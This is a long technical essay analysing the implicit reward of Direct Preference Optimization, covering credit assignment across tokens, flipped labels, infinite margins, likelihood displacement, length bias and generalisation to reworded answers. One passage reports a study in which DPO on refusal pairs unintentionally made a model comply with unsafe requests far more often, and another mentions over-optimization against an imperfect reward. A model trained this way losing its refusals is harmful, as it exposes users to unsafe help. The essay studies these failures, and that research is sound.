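Suppose that β is 0.1 and that the chances of success in the minus-sign example, 70 percent after line 30 and 5 percent after line 31, are those of the reference model. The ordinary advantage of line 31 was −0.65, but V\* falls only from 0.964 to 0.701, so the line's implicit reward is −0.264, almost exactly β ln(0.05/0.70). With chances of 7 percent and 0.5 percent, the ordinary advantage would be ten times smaller, but the implicit reward would be nearly the same.

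So with a small β and a right-or-wrong reward, an ideal DPO model's implicit reward measures the proportional change in the chance of success. Line 31 would still stand out as the mistake. But the values aren't interchangeable with the advantages in the earlier example, and even perfect versions of the two measures could differ on which of two mistakes was worse.

### What limited data leave open

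In the two-token example, we assumed we knew the rewards of all four answers. Suppose instead that the dataset compares only AC with BD, and that people choose AC 75 percent of the time. The best margin is ln 3, because σ(ln 3) = 0.75. Many policies have this margin, including one that puts all the credit on the first token and one that puts it all on the second.

The first-token policy writes A first with probability 0.75 and B with probability 0.25, then picks the second token at random. The second-token policy picks the first token at random, then writes C with probability 0.75 and D with probability 0.25. Both give AC a probability of 0.375 and BD a probability of 0.125, and both have the lowest possible DPO loss.

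| Policy | A | C after A | B | D after B | Predicted share preferring AD to BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All credit on the first token | 0.405 | 0 | −0.693 | 0 | 75% |
| All credit on the second token | 0 | 0.405 | 0 | −0.693 | 25% |
| Optimal policy for the full rewards | 0.288 | 0.405 | −0.405 | 0 | 50% |

The last column is a prediction about answers not in the dataset. More comparisons of AC with BD would never show which prediction is right, no matter how clean the labels are. A comparison of AD with BC would rule out at least one of the first two policies.

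The full distribution over answers determines exactly one set of next-token probabilities, and so one set of log-ratios for a given reference model. Blondel and colleagues show how to calculate these probabilities. The probability of A is the sum of the probabilities of all answers that begin with A, and the probability of C after A is the probability of AC divided by that sum. In the example, three accurate margins, between AC and each of the other answers, are enough to determine the full distribution. For real answers, even short ones, there are far more possibilities than any dataset could cover.

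When the data don't determine how to split the credit between tokens, the split depends on the network. The simplest case is a policy stored as a lookup table with separate logits for each context. Training it on AC against BD in very small gradient steps from the uniform reference puts about 0.30 on A, 0.15 on C, −0.43 on B and −0.22 on D. Roughly two thirds of the margin comes from the first token because A and B compete in the same context, so raising A's logit and lowering B's both shift probability from B to A. C and D appear in different contexts, so each context gets only one of these two updates. The split doesn't depend on the merits of the tokens. A transformer shares parameters across contexts and will split the credit differently, but the pair still doesn't determine what that split should be.

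### One weight for all tokens in a pair

The gradient of the DPO loss has the same limitation, because its weight depends only on the pair's overall implicit margin. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) write the gradient out token by token in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*. Every token of the chosen answer gets the pair's weight with a plus sign, and every token of the rejected answer gets it with a minus sign, so a comma gets as much weight as a token that decided the comparison.

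Saini and colleagues caution that equal weights don't produce equal effects. The push on a token's own logit, for instance, is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. A token with a probability of 0.99 therefore gets an eightieth of the push that a token with a probability of 0.2 gets. This difference reflects how predictable the token was, not how much it contributed to the quality of the answer.

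The one exception to the equal treatment is when two answers begin with the same words. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gradient terms for the shared opening cancel exactly, so the update starts at the first token that differs. Suppose the solution with the dropped minus sign is paired with a correct one, and their first 30 lines are identical. The gradient terms for the 750 tokens in those lines cancel. The other 1,250 tokens of the wrong solution all get the same negative weight, although the mistake is in only about 25 of them.

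This is a practical problem for Fodeh and colleagues, who work on extracting structured records from text. In their two datasets, the tokens that determine whether a record is correct make up only about 20 and 13 percent of the output, and the rest is punctuation, field names and other formatting. They also point out that the margin can grow while some tokens of the chosen answer become less likely, as long as other tokens compensate. DPO has no term that keeps the probability of any particular correct token from falling.

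So if DPO learns which tokens matter, it must learn this by generalising across pairs. Over many answers, the updates to harmless phrases mostly cancel, while the updates to a typical mistake accumulate because the mistake appears mainly in rejected answers. This is similar to reinforcement learning with a score spread evenly across tokens. Because the network shares its parameters across contexts, what it learns about the mistake in one problem can carry over to another.

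A rough calculation shows how much repetition this takes. Suppose all pushes have the same size. A harmless phrase that appears 600 times, each time in a chosen or rejected answer at random, has a net push of zero, give or take about 24. An error that appears 60 times, always in rejected answers, has a net push of −60 and stands out. An error that appears only twice has a net push of −2, which is too small to distinguish it from the harmless phrases. Generalisation also can't separate what makes an answer good from features that merely occur alongside it. If good answers happen to contain more bullet points, the bullet points will get credit too.

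Ordinary preference data seem to allow some of this cancellation. Saini and colleagues studied HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons between chatbot answers, and found that 69 distinct tokens made up 55 percent of the text. They then tested how removing tokens affected PairRM, an existing reward model. PairRM agreed with the human labels 67.8 percent of the time on complete answers, but only 51.7 percent, close to chance, when just the frequent tokens were left. Agreement was 61.4 percent when the frequent tokens were removed, compared with 56.7 percent when the same number of tokens were removed at random. Cutting up answers makes them incoherent, so the exact figures don't mean much, but most of the information about preferences evidently lies in the rarer tokens.

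### The evidence from Reddit summaries

*From $r$ to $Q^*$* looked for token credit in the open model Pythia 2.8B after DPO training on summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a job applicant who had told an interviewer they expected between $38,000 and $45,000 was offered $38,000 and wondered whether to negotiate. The researchers introduced two errors into a correct summary of the post, changing the offer to $250,000 and the entry-level position to a management position. They then coloured each token by its implicit reward.

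The altered tokens stood out, while the others kept similar values in both versions. The second error also stood out, even though the first had already made the summary wrong. Two more examples in the paper are a "busted knee" in a summary of a post about shin splints and an "iPhone" in a summary of a question about video cameras.

These pictures show that training on labels for whole answers can sometimes assign credit to individual tokens, but they are weak evidence that it does so reliably. The paper calls them qualitative and doesn't report how often the method finds an error or raises a false alarm. The errors are also obvious, since each contradicts the post. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) has a similar picture in which ordinary DPO fails to single out the important tokens, but that picture was meant to show the benefits of a modified method.

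A simpler explanation is that training could have made the model more confident in general. Suppose the reference model gives "38" a probability of 0.9 and "250" a probability of 0.001, and training only squares the odds between every pair of tokens. The log-ratio of "250" is then 6.8 lower than that of "38", although the model has learned nothing specific about salaries. Comparing the trained model with one that had only become more confident would show how much of the effect comes from preferences.

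The paper's quantitative evidence comes from beam search, a method of generating text that keeps several partial answers at once, extends each of them, and retains the most probable. If we substitute the formula for the log-ratio into the total that a search should maximize, the intermediate values cancel again:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{K} \big[ r(s_t,a_t) + \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t) \big] + V^*(s_{K+1}) = V^*(s_0) + \beta \sum_{t=0}^{K} \log \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)$$

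Since V\*(s_0) is the same for all answers to a prompt, the most probable partial answer under the optimal policy is the one with the highest total of reward, reference log-probability and future value. A search can therefore use the policy alone, without the reward model and value network it would normally need.

The researchers tried this on 256 test prompts with DPO models trained at three settings of β, and GPT-4 compared the results with the summaries that people had preferred. Keeping five partial answers improved the win rate by 10 to 15 percent over keeping one. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. The researchers interpret this as over-optimization, which also happens when a policy is optimized too far against an imperfect reward model.

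With 256 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near one half is about 3 percentage points, so the improvement is probably real. But the experiment doesn't directly test the token rewards, because beam search ranks partial answers by their probability under the policy, not by their log-ratios, and the two rankings can differ. The effect also isn't specific to DPO, since a 6-billion-parameter model trained with PPO on the same task improved when the search kept two partial answers and got worse when it kept more. This fits the theory, which applies to any policy near the optimum of the penalised objective, but the improvement could also occur simply because searching for probable text avoids some of the mistakes that random sampling makes.

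In *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model with DPO and used its log-ratios to score the tokens in a larger dataset. They then trained other models on only 30 percent of the tokens, those with the highest scores in chosen answers and the lowest in rejected ones. This beat the competing methods they tested, even when the model being trained had up to 16.8 times as many parameters as the scoring model. But their loss also differs from DPO's in other ways, such as a correction for length, so we can't attribute the improvement to the choice of tokens alone.

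Saini and colleagues tested this method on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, where it had a length-corrected win rate of 50.6 percent on AlpacaEval 2, against 49.7 percent for ordinary DPO. Their own method, which ignores the log-ratios and drops the most frequent tokens from the loss, reached 52.8 percent. Zhao and colleagues found that the tokens a DPO model scores highest change during training, with only limited overlap between the top tokens early and late.

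## What makes the implicit reward inaccurate?

A token's true advantage doesn't change while a model trains, so if the tokens that a DPO model scores highest keep changing, some of the scores must be wrong. More data corrects some of these errors but has no effect on others, although all of them are commonly called noise.

### Bias, random variation and rounding

Suppose we train the same model many times, each time with freshly collected labels and a new random order of the data, and look at the implicit margin between the same two answers. Call the true margin m\*, the margin after one particular run m, and the average over all the runs m̄. The computer works with limited precision, so it reports a slightly different number, m_c. The total error is then

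$$m_c - m^* = \underbrace{(\bar m - m^*)}_{\text{systematic bias}} + \underbrace{(m - \bar m)}_{\text{random variation}} + \underbrace{(m_c - m)}_{\text{numerical error}}$$

Collecting more pairs or averaging the rewards of several trained models reduces random variation but not systematic bias. The error is entirely bias in the case that Gopalan and colleagues constructed, where the implicit reward ranks the best of three answers last despite unlimited clean labels. The same is true of errors from relying on surface wording that happens to accompany good answers in the training pairs. Numerical error comes from rounding in the log-probabilities, and it can matter because a log-ratio is often a small difference between two large numbers.

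### Wrong labels

Take two answers to a prompt, and let η be the share of people who would prefer the first. If u is the implicit margin between them, the average DPO loss over many clean labels is

$$-\eta \log \sigma(u) - (1-\eta)\log \sigma(-u)$$

The slope of this expression is σ(u) − η, so the loss is lowest when σ(u) = η, which means a margin of log(η/(1−η)).

Now suppose that some labels flip, perhaps because annotators misread an answer or click the wrong button. Let ε₀ be the chance that a label for the first answer flips, and ε₁ the chance that a label for the second one does. The share of recorded labels that favour the first answer is

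$$q = (1-\varepsilon_0)\,\eta + \varepsilon_1\,(1-\eta)$$

The loss keeps its form, with q in place of η. The best margin is therefore log(q/(1−q)), as Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) show in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*. If 20 percent of labels flip in both directions, the margins change as follows:

| Share who prefer the first answer (η) | Share of recorded labels (q) | Best margin, clean labels | Best margin, noisy labels |
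|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.794 | 4.60 | 1.35 |

Label flips distort strong preferences most. Even if people were unanimous, q couldn't exceed 0.8, so the margin couldn't exceed ln 4, or about 1.39. Although each flip is random, the flips bias the margin systematically. Collecting a million more labels with the same flip rate would make the estimate of 0.74 more precise but wouldn't recover the 0.9.

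If annotation errors flip labels at the same rate in both directions, and that rate is below one half, the reward margins shrink but the ranking stays the same. Unequal rates can reverse the ranking. Suppose annotators sometimes favour the longer answer by mistake, flipping 40 percent of the labels for the shorter answer and none for the longer one. If 60 percent of people prefer the shorter answer, it gets 36 percent of the recorded labels, and the margin in its favour that minimises the DPO loss changes from +0.41 to −0.58.

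An explicit reward model trained on the same labels has the same optimal margins, so none of this is specific to DPO. However, *PLC-DPO* (2026) points out that in DPO a flipped pair produces a gradient directly on the policy. Developers using the classical pipeline can at least test the reward model, and discard it, before it influences the policy.

If we knew the flip rate, we could correct for it. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume a single rate ε for both directions and replace the loss on each pair with

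$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

where L(y_w, y_l) is the DPO loss with the recorded label and L(y_l, y_w) is the loss with the label reversed. Averaged over the random flips, this equals the DPO loss on clean labels, so the bias disappears. The price is more random variation. Their bound on the policy's estimation error, which they prove for a simplified class of policies, grows by a factor of 1/(1−2ε), while more pairs reduce it only by the square root of their number. Keeping the same bound would therefore take about 2.8 times as many pairs at a flip rate of 20 percent, and 25 times as many at 40 percent.

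Label smoothing, an older remedy, adds the two losses with weights 1−ε and ε instead of subtracting one from the other. It keeps the model from becoming too confident but makes this bias worse. For the pair with η = 0.9, smoothing at the true flip rate of 20 percent lowers the best margin from 1.05 to 0.59.

However, nobody knows the flip rate of a real dataset. It can't be inferred from how often annotators agree, because two careful people can disagree about which answer is better. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning ε by cross-validation. Qu and colleagues instead train a small network to weight the pairs, and they judge the weights by whether the policy's preferences stay the same after a program translates the prompt into Chinese and back. Their method's advantage over other variants of DPO was largest at medium and high flip rates.

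Some of the damage from flipped labels is probably permanent. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared several corrections on simulated data. None could undo flips on pairs with nearly even preferences, which makes sense, because a flipped label on a pair that splits people 52 to 48 looks just like ordinary disagreement. When 40 percent of the labels were flipped and an irrelevant feature influenced which ones, no method recovered the direction of the true preferences.

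### Pairs with only one label

When a pair has only one label, q is 1, so no finite margin minimises the loss. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves this for datasets in which no answer appears in more than one pair, assuming that every answer has its own adjustable parameter. Changing β affects only how fast the margin grows toward infinity during training.

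The margin grows more and more slowly, because the gradient fades as the margin grows. If plain gradient descent acts directly on the margin, reaching 10 takes about 145 times as many steps as reaching 5. Real training stops long before the margin could become infinite, but a pair that splits people 55 to 45 and a pair on which they nearly all agree may carry the same single label and so get the same push. The label on the 55-to-45 pair also has a 45 percent chance of favouring the less popular answer and pushing the margin the wrong way.

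Collecting a few more labels per pair may still leave the best margin infinite. If 90 percent of people prefer an answer, ten independent labels will all agree about 35 percent of the time, and in those cases the margin that minimises the loss is infinite. Single labels are usable because a network shares its parameters across pairs. Many similar pairs with one label each can then act like one pair with many labels, as long as the network doesn't memorise them individually.

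Fisch and colleagues propose to put an explicit reward model back into the process. Their method, reward model distillation, first trains a reward model r on the preference pairs. It then trains the policy to match the differences between that model's scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\Delta r - \Delta \hat r\big)^{2}\Big]$$

Here Δr is the gap between the reward model's scores for two answers to the same prompt, and Δr̂ is the gap between the answers' implicit rewards. If the reward model scores one answer 2 points above the other and β is 0.1, the target for the gap between their log-ratios is 20. The loss rises again if the gap exceeds 20. Training with this loss requires no labels, so it can use any pair of answers. If the pairs cover every possible answer, the optimum is the same as that of the penalised objective with r as the reward.

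Distillation doesn't remove the problem, because the reward model still learns from single labels. But it lets developers regularise the reward model separately, or train several and compare them, before using the scores to train the policy.

To test this, Fisch and colleagues relabelled pairs of Reddit summaries with a reward model whose preferences they treated as the truth. They then built training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won from 20 to 80 percent of the time. In the sets where it won half the time or less, every version of distillation beat DPO, and the best version generally used five reward models with different leanings on length. On ordinary dialogue data, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, distillation from a single reward model and DPO each won 48.2 percent of their direct comparisons. So a finite target made no visible difference when the data had no built-in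 bias. The danger of infinite margins therefore depends on how large the margins become during training, and in runs of ordinary length they may not become very large. These tests also compare the policies' answers, not the accuracy of their implicit rewards.

### When both answers become less likely

At β = 0.1, a margin of 2.2 requires a gap of 22 between the two log-ratios. Training can produce this gap by raising the chosen answer's log-probability by 11 and lowering the rejected answer's by 11, or by lowering the chosen answer's by 10 and the rejected answer's by 32. The DPO loss is the same in both cases. In practice, both answers often become less likely, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on this tendency.

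Part of the explanation is that the average implicit reward of the reference model's own answers, −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), drops below zero as soon as the policy changes. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* points out that developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers before DPO. Those answers then resemble the reference model's own samples, so their average implicit reward should fall however the policy changes. In the paper's experiment with Reddit summaries, the chosen answers' implicit rewards stayed above zero without this fine-tuning. The formula constrains only an average, so the implicit reward of a particular chosen answer doesn't have to fall.

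Implicit rewards can fall without becoming inaccurate. In the earlier example with three answers, they rank every answer correctly, although their average over the reference model's choices is −0.016. Whether a fall causes errors depends on which answers gain the lost probability. Probabilities add up to 1, so if both answers in a pair become less likely, other answers must become more likely. The implicit rewards of those other answers then rise, even though no preference label supports the increase.

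Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the chosen answers' probability. They consider it benign if the probability moves to answers that are about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. They produced both kinds by training models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but the answers that gained the most were variants such as lowercase "yes". When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained the most.

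The implicit reward is inaccurate because of how a language model computes its probabilities. The model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, h, and each token as a fixed-length list of numbers, W. A token's logit is the inner product of h and the token's W. A gradient step widens the gap between the logits of a chosen and a rejected token by moving h in the direction of W_chosen − W_rejected, which cancels out whatever the two tokens have in common.

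In an invented example, the tokens "Yes", "No" and "Never" are each represented by two numbers. The first number stands for negation and is the same for "No" and "Never". The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, 2), and "Yes" happens to have a larger second number than "No".

| Token | W | Probability | Change in logit | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (1, 1) | 0.6 | +2 | −0.2 |
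| Never (rejected) | (1, −1) | 0.1 | −2 | −4.2 |
| Yes | (−1, 2) | 0.3 | +4 | +1.8 |

The changes are rates for a very small step that moves only h. The probability-weighted average change in logit is 2.2, and a token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than that. The logit of "No" rises by 2, so "No" loses probability even though its margin over "Never" grows by 4.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the same analysis. They sum the internal representations of each answer's tokens, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the chosen answer's sum. They then trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different levels of this score. The chosen answers' probabilities rose when scores were low and fell more as scores increased. The number of edits separating the two answers, which earlier work had suggested as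 the cause of displacement, didn't predict it in these tests.

They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. The model wrote two answers to each prompt, and the labels ranked refusals above compliance. But for over 70 percent of prompts both answers were refusals, so most pairs compared two very similar answers. After training, the model's refusal rate had fallen from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, and compliance had risen from 25.6 to 66.6 percent. The log-ratio was therefore positive for compliance as a class and negative for refusal, which means the implicit reward favoured compliance overall, even though it was trained only to favour refusals. Training on just the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest similarity scores (adjusted for length) largely prevented the fall in refusals.

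This is an unusually bad case. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved models on general instructions, where displacement may mostly be benign. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why answers can improve while their probabilities fall. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO, most tokens had log-ratios between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest log-ratio in an answer was typically around −10. So a few outlier tokens account for much of the fall, and the rest of the answer changes little.

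Im and colleagues added a penalty that discourages changes in the two answers' combined probability, and they averaged the log-ratios over each answer's length. On the same Llama model, the implicit reward's accuracy rose from 74.7 to 77.2 percent on UltraFeedback, the training dataset. On two datasets not used in training, it rose from 68.2 to 75.0 percent on HelpSteer2 but fell from 59.6 to 58.7 percent on HH-RLHF. Unconstrained displacement therefore seems to make the implicit reward somewhat less accurate, though part of the gain may come from the averaging.

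### How errors add up in long answers

The implicit reward of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so it also sums their errors. Suppose each token's log-ratio has an independent random error with standard deviation s, plus a constant bias b. For an answer of T tokens, the random errors give the reward a standard deviation of βs√T, and the bias shifts it by βbT. With β = 0.1, s = 0.05 and b = 0.001, we get:

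| Tokens | Standard deviation from random errors | Shift from constant bias |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 2,500 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

These hypothetical figures show how a bias too small to notice in a short answer can outgrow the random errors in a long one. If two 10,000-token answers truly differ by 1 point, the random errors in both would give the margin a standard deviation of 0.71 and reverse the ranking about 8 percent of the time. The constant bias would cancel between answers of equal length, but it would add 0.5 to the margin of a 10,000-token answer over a 5,000-token one.

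Real errors are less regular than those in the table. If the errors on neighbouring tokens tend to have the same sign, the random part grows faster than √T. A few tokens can also dominate the sum, because of the outliers that Im and colleagues found. At β = 0.1, one token with a log-ratio of −10 lowers the reward by 1, as much as the constant bias in the table adds over 10,000 tokens.

The implicit reward is probably also biased by which model wrote the answer. The log-ratio is negative on average over the reference model's answers, as noted above, but its average over the policy's own answers is KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is positive. The same holds at every token, so the running total tends to fall in text from the reference model and rise in text from the policy, and it can drift further in longer answers.

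Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) observed the upward drift in *LaSeR*, a paper on models that score their own solutions. They used Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B to sample 32 solutions to one problem from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and compared the model's probabilities with those of Qwen2.5-7B-Base. In all 32 solutions the cumulative log-ratio rose with the number of tokens, and longer solutions tended to finish higher. They conclude that the implicit reward isn't a reliable guide to correctness, since wrong solutions are usually longer than correct ones.

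The sample is very small, and Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B was trained with reinforcement learning, not DPO. The theory also predicts some upward drift for any policy's own answers. But if the policy were optimal for a right-or-wrong reward, each solution's total would equal its reward minus the value of the prompt. All correct solutions would then have the same total, whatever their length, and all wrong ones would share a different total. Totals that keep rising with length don't fit that pattern.

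Drawing on experiments by Park and colleagues, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that DPO's implicit reward shows a similar contrast, correlating only weakly with answer length on the preference data but substantially on the policy's own answers. Adding a length penalty to the training objective shortened the answers, but length still explained 19 to 37 percent of the variance in the implicit reward in 11 of 12 settings (correlations of about 0.44 to 0.61).

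The simplest remedy is to divide the sum by the number of tokens. The technical report *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a model trained this way, with β raised to 5 to offset the smaller values. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) instead proposes randomly sampling the same number of tokens from each answer and summing over only those.

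Averaging the log-ratios over tokens cancels a constant per-token bias when comparing answers of any length, but it also reduces the effect of the tokens that matter. In a 10,000-token solution, a token with a log-ratio of −10 lowers the averaged reward by only 0.005, even at β = 5. The average also lacks the theoretical meaning of the sum.

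## Does it rank answers worse than a separate reward model?

An error in the implicit reward changes which of two answers ranks higher only if it is larger than the true margin between them. The usual test of a reward model is therefore its ranking accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Researchers measure it on pairs held out of training. Random guessing would score 50 percent.

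This test uses only the sign of each margin, so the implicit reward's arbitrary level and scale don't affect its accuracy. Noisy labels keep the best possible accuracy below 100 percent for every kind of reward model. The fair comparison is with an explicit reward model trained from the same language model on the same pairs.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, made this comparison with three instruction-tuned models: Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model both as an explicit reward model and with DPO, tuning the settings separately for each method. The training pairs came from UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. They tested the models on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on pairs from five other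 datasets, including Reddit summaries and long answers to questions.

| Starting model | Same dataset, explicit | Same dataset, implicit | Other datasets, explicit | Other datasets, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 74.5% | 73.4% | 64.0% | 60.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 77.8% | 78.8% | 67.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.6% | 77.8% | 67.3% | 64.1% |

These figures are averages over the three training datasets. On familiar data the two methods were about equal, with the explicit reward model more accurate in 52 percent of the experiments. On unfamiliar data it was more accurate in over 90 percent. Lin and colleagues report that the implicit reward lost 3 percentage points of accuracy on average and 7 at most.

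The results for single datasets are less uniform. For Gemma-2B, the implicit reward did slightly better than the explicit model in four of the 15 combinations of training data and unfamiliar test data. After training on Chatbot Arena, for example, it scored 68.8 percent on Nectar, another set of chat comparisons, while the explicit model scored 67.8 percent. After training on HH-RLHF, it scored 64.0 percent on Nectar, and the explicit model scored 68.9 percent.

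Datasets differ in many ways at once, so the researchers ran two further experiments with Gemma-2B that each changed only one thing. They changed the prompts in the first experiment by training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles that the same labelers had compared. The second experiment kept UltraFeedback's prompts but used new answers, which Llama-3-8B models wrote and GPT-4 compared. The explicit reward model was more accurate in both experiments.

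A few points of accuracy can matter when a reward model labels new training data. In iterative DPO, a policy generates several answers to each new prompt, and the answers a reward model scores highest and lowest become a new preference pair. Lin and colleagues ran two rounds of this with Gemma-2B, starting from a DPO model with a length-corrected win rate of 10.1 percent against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. The win rate rose to 13.9 percent with an explicit reward model and to 11.1 percent with the implicit reward.

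### Why a paraphrase can lose reward

It is odd that the two methods differ, since they share a starting network, a dataset and a loss function. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the difference to how each reward changes after a single training step. To simplify the analysis, they assume that the network's internal representations stay fixed and only its last layer learns.

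In an explicit reward model, the last layer is a list of numbers u, and the score of an answer is the inner product of u and h, the representation of the whole prompt and answer. Suppose the model takes one gradient step on a pair with prompt x, chosen answer y_w and rejected answer y_l. The score of some other answer ȳ to a prompt x̄ then changes by

$$\Delta r_{\mathrm{explicit}} = \eta\, g\, \big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l} \big\rangle$$

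where η is the learning rate and g is the same weight as in the DPO gradient. The new answer gains if its representation is more closely aligned with the chosen answer's than with the rejected one's. Language models tend to represent texts with similar meanings in similar ways, so a paraphrase of the chosen answer should gain too, even if it doesn't share a single word with it.

In the implicit reward, the last layer is the table that holds a list of numbers W for every token in the vocabulary. To a close approximation, the same step changes the new answer's reward by

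$$\Delta r_{\mathrm{implicit}} \approx \eta\, g\, \beta^2 \left[ \sum_{k,l} \rho_{k,l}(y_w) \big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}},\, h_{x,y_{w,<l}} \big\rangle - \sum_{k,l} \rho_{k,l}(y_l) \big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}},\, h_{x,y_{l,<l}} \big\rangle \right]$$

The sums compare every position k in the new answer with every position l in a training answer. Representations still matter, but a coefficient ρ now multiplies each comparison, and it depends on the tokens themselves. For a training answer y,

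$$\rho_{k,l}(y) = \mathbb{1}[\bar y_k = y_l] - \pi(\bar y_k \mid x, y_{<l}) - \pi(y_l \mid \bar x, \bar y_{<k}) + \sum_{v} \pi(v \mid \bar x, \bar y_{<k})\,\pi(v \mid x, y_{<l})$$

The first term is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The next two are large when each token would have been a likely choice in the other's place. The last measures how closely the two sets of next-token probabilities agree. If the tokens match, ρ is positive. If they differ but are good substitutes, ρ is usually negative, so a word that could have replaced a word in the chosen answer tends to lose reward.

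For example, suppose a prompt has four possible one-word answers, and the model takes a training step on a pair in which "Yes" beats "No". For the explicit reward model, suppose h is a single number measuring agreement.

| Answer | Probability | Change in log-probability | h | Change in explicit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (chosen) | 0.50 | +0.65 | 1.0 | +2.0 |
| Sure (not in the pair) | 0.30 | −0.35 | 0.9 | +1.8 |
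| No (rejected) | 0.15 | −1.35 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| Nope (not in the pair) | 0.05 | −0.35 | −0.9 | −1.8 |

The changes are rates for a very small step, leaving out constant factors. The step raises the logit of "Yes" by 1 and lowers that of "No" by 1. The logits of "Sure" and "Nope" don't change, because neither word is in the pair. The probability-weighted average logit rises by 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35, so the implicit rewards of "Sure" and "Nope" both fall by 0.35. "Sure" loses reward even though it means the same as "Yes", because the probabilities must sum to 1. An optimal policy would give equally good answers equal implicit rewards, so this is a real error. The explicit scores have no fixed total, and the score for "Sure" rises along with the score for "Yes".

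In the analysis of likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, the harm came from a step that changed h. Here the step changes only W, not h, but probability again shifts between answers in ways that no label supports.

### A theorem about unseen tokens

"Sure" and "Nope" lose exactly the same amount, so the margin between them stays at zero. Razin and colleagues prove that this holds in general when the representations are fixed, every training answer is one token long, and both kinds of reward model can rank all the training pairs correctly. They also assume that training uses gradient descent with a small enough learning rate, and that the test answers are single tokens that never appear as answers in training.

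Both reward models then eventually rank every training pair correctly. The implicit reward's accuracy on the test pairs stays at exactly 50 percent throughout training, however good the representations are, because training never updates W for the test tokens. The explicit reward model eventually ranks correctly at least the test pairs that are ranked correctly by the linear rule that separates the chosen from the rejected training answers by the widest margin. Whether that rule works on new tokens depends on the representations, so the theorem shows that an explicit reward model can generalise to new tokens, but not that it always will.

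The assumptions are far from ordinary practice, because real training changes the representations and two long answers in the same language nearly always share many tokens. Razin and colleagues also report that Im and Li (2025) proved, under similar conditions, that the implicit reward can generalise well to new prompts if the answers appeared in training. The mechanism therefore predicts that the implicit reward will rank answers less accurately specifically when their wording is new, which experiments can check.

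### Tests with reworded answers

In the first experiment, Razin and colleagues took prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement, and wrote four answers that agree, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four that disagree, such as "My judgement: no". They trained four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer agreement. Unlike in the example, they updated the whole network.

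Both kinds of reward model ranked the original answers perfectly, on new prompts as well as old ones. The researchers then replaced those answers with paraphrases, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The explicit reward models still scored 100 percent, but the implicit rewards scored about 2 percent.

An accuracy of 2 percent is far worse than guessing, so the implicit reward distinguished the paraphrases but ranked them in the wrong order. The theorem that predicts 50 percent doesn't cover this case, but the full formula for longer answers allows it. With one-word answers, the terms for the chosen and rejected answers share a context, and everything specific to the new word cancels out. In longer answers the contexts differ, so these parts don't cancel. However, there were only two paraphrases of each kind, so the 2 percent comes from four combinations of answers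 repeated over many prompts. The result shows that a complete reversal can happen, but not how often it would with natural text.

In the second experiment, which used ordinary data, the researchers trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They then tested the models on 200 held-out pairs, on the same pairs after GPT-4.1 had paraphrased the answers or translated them into French or Spanish, and on mathematics and code.

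| Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
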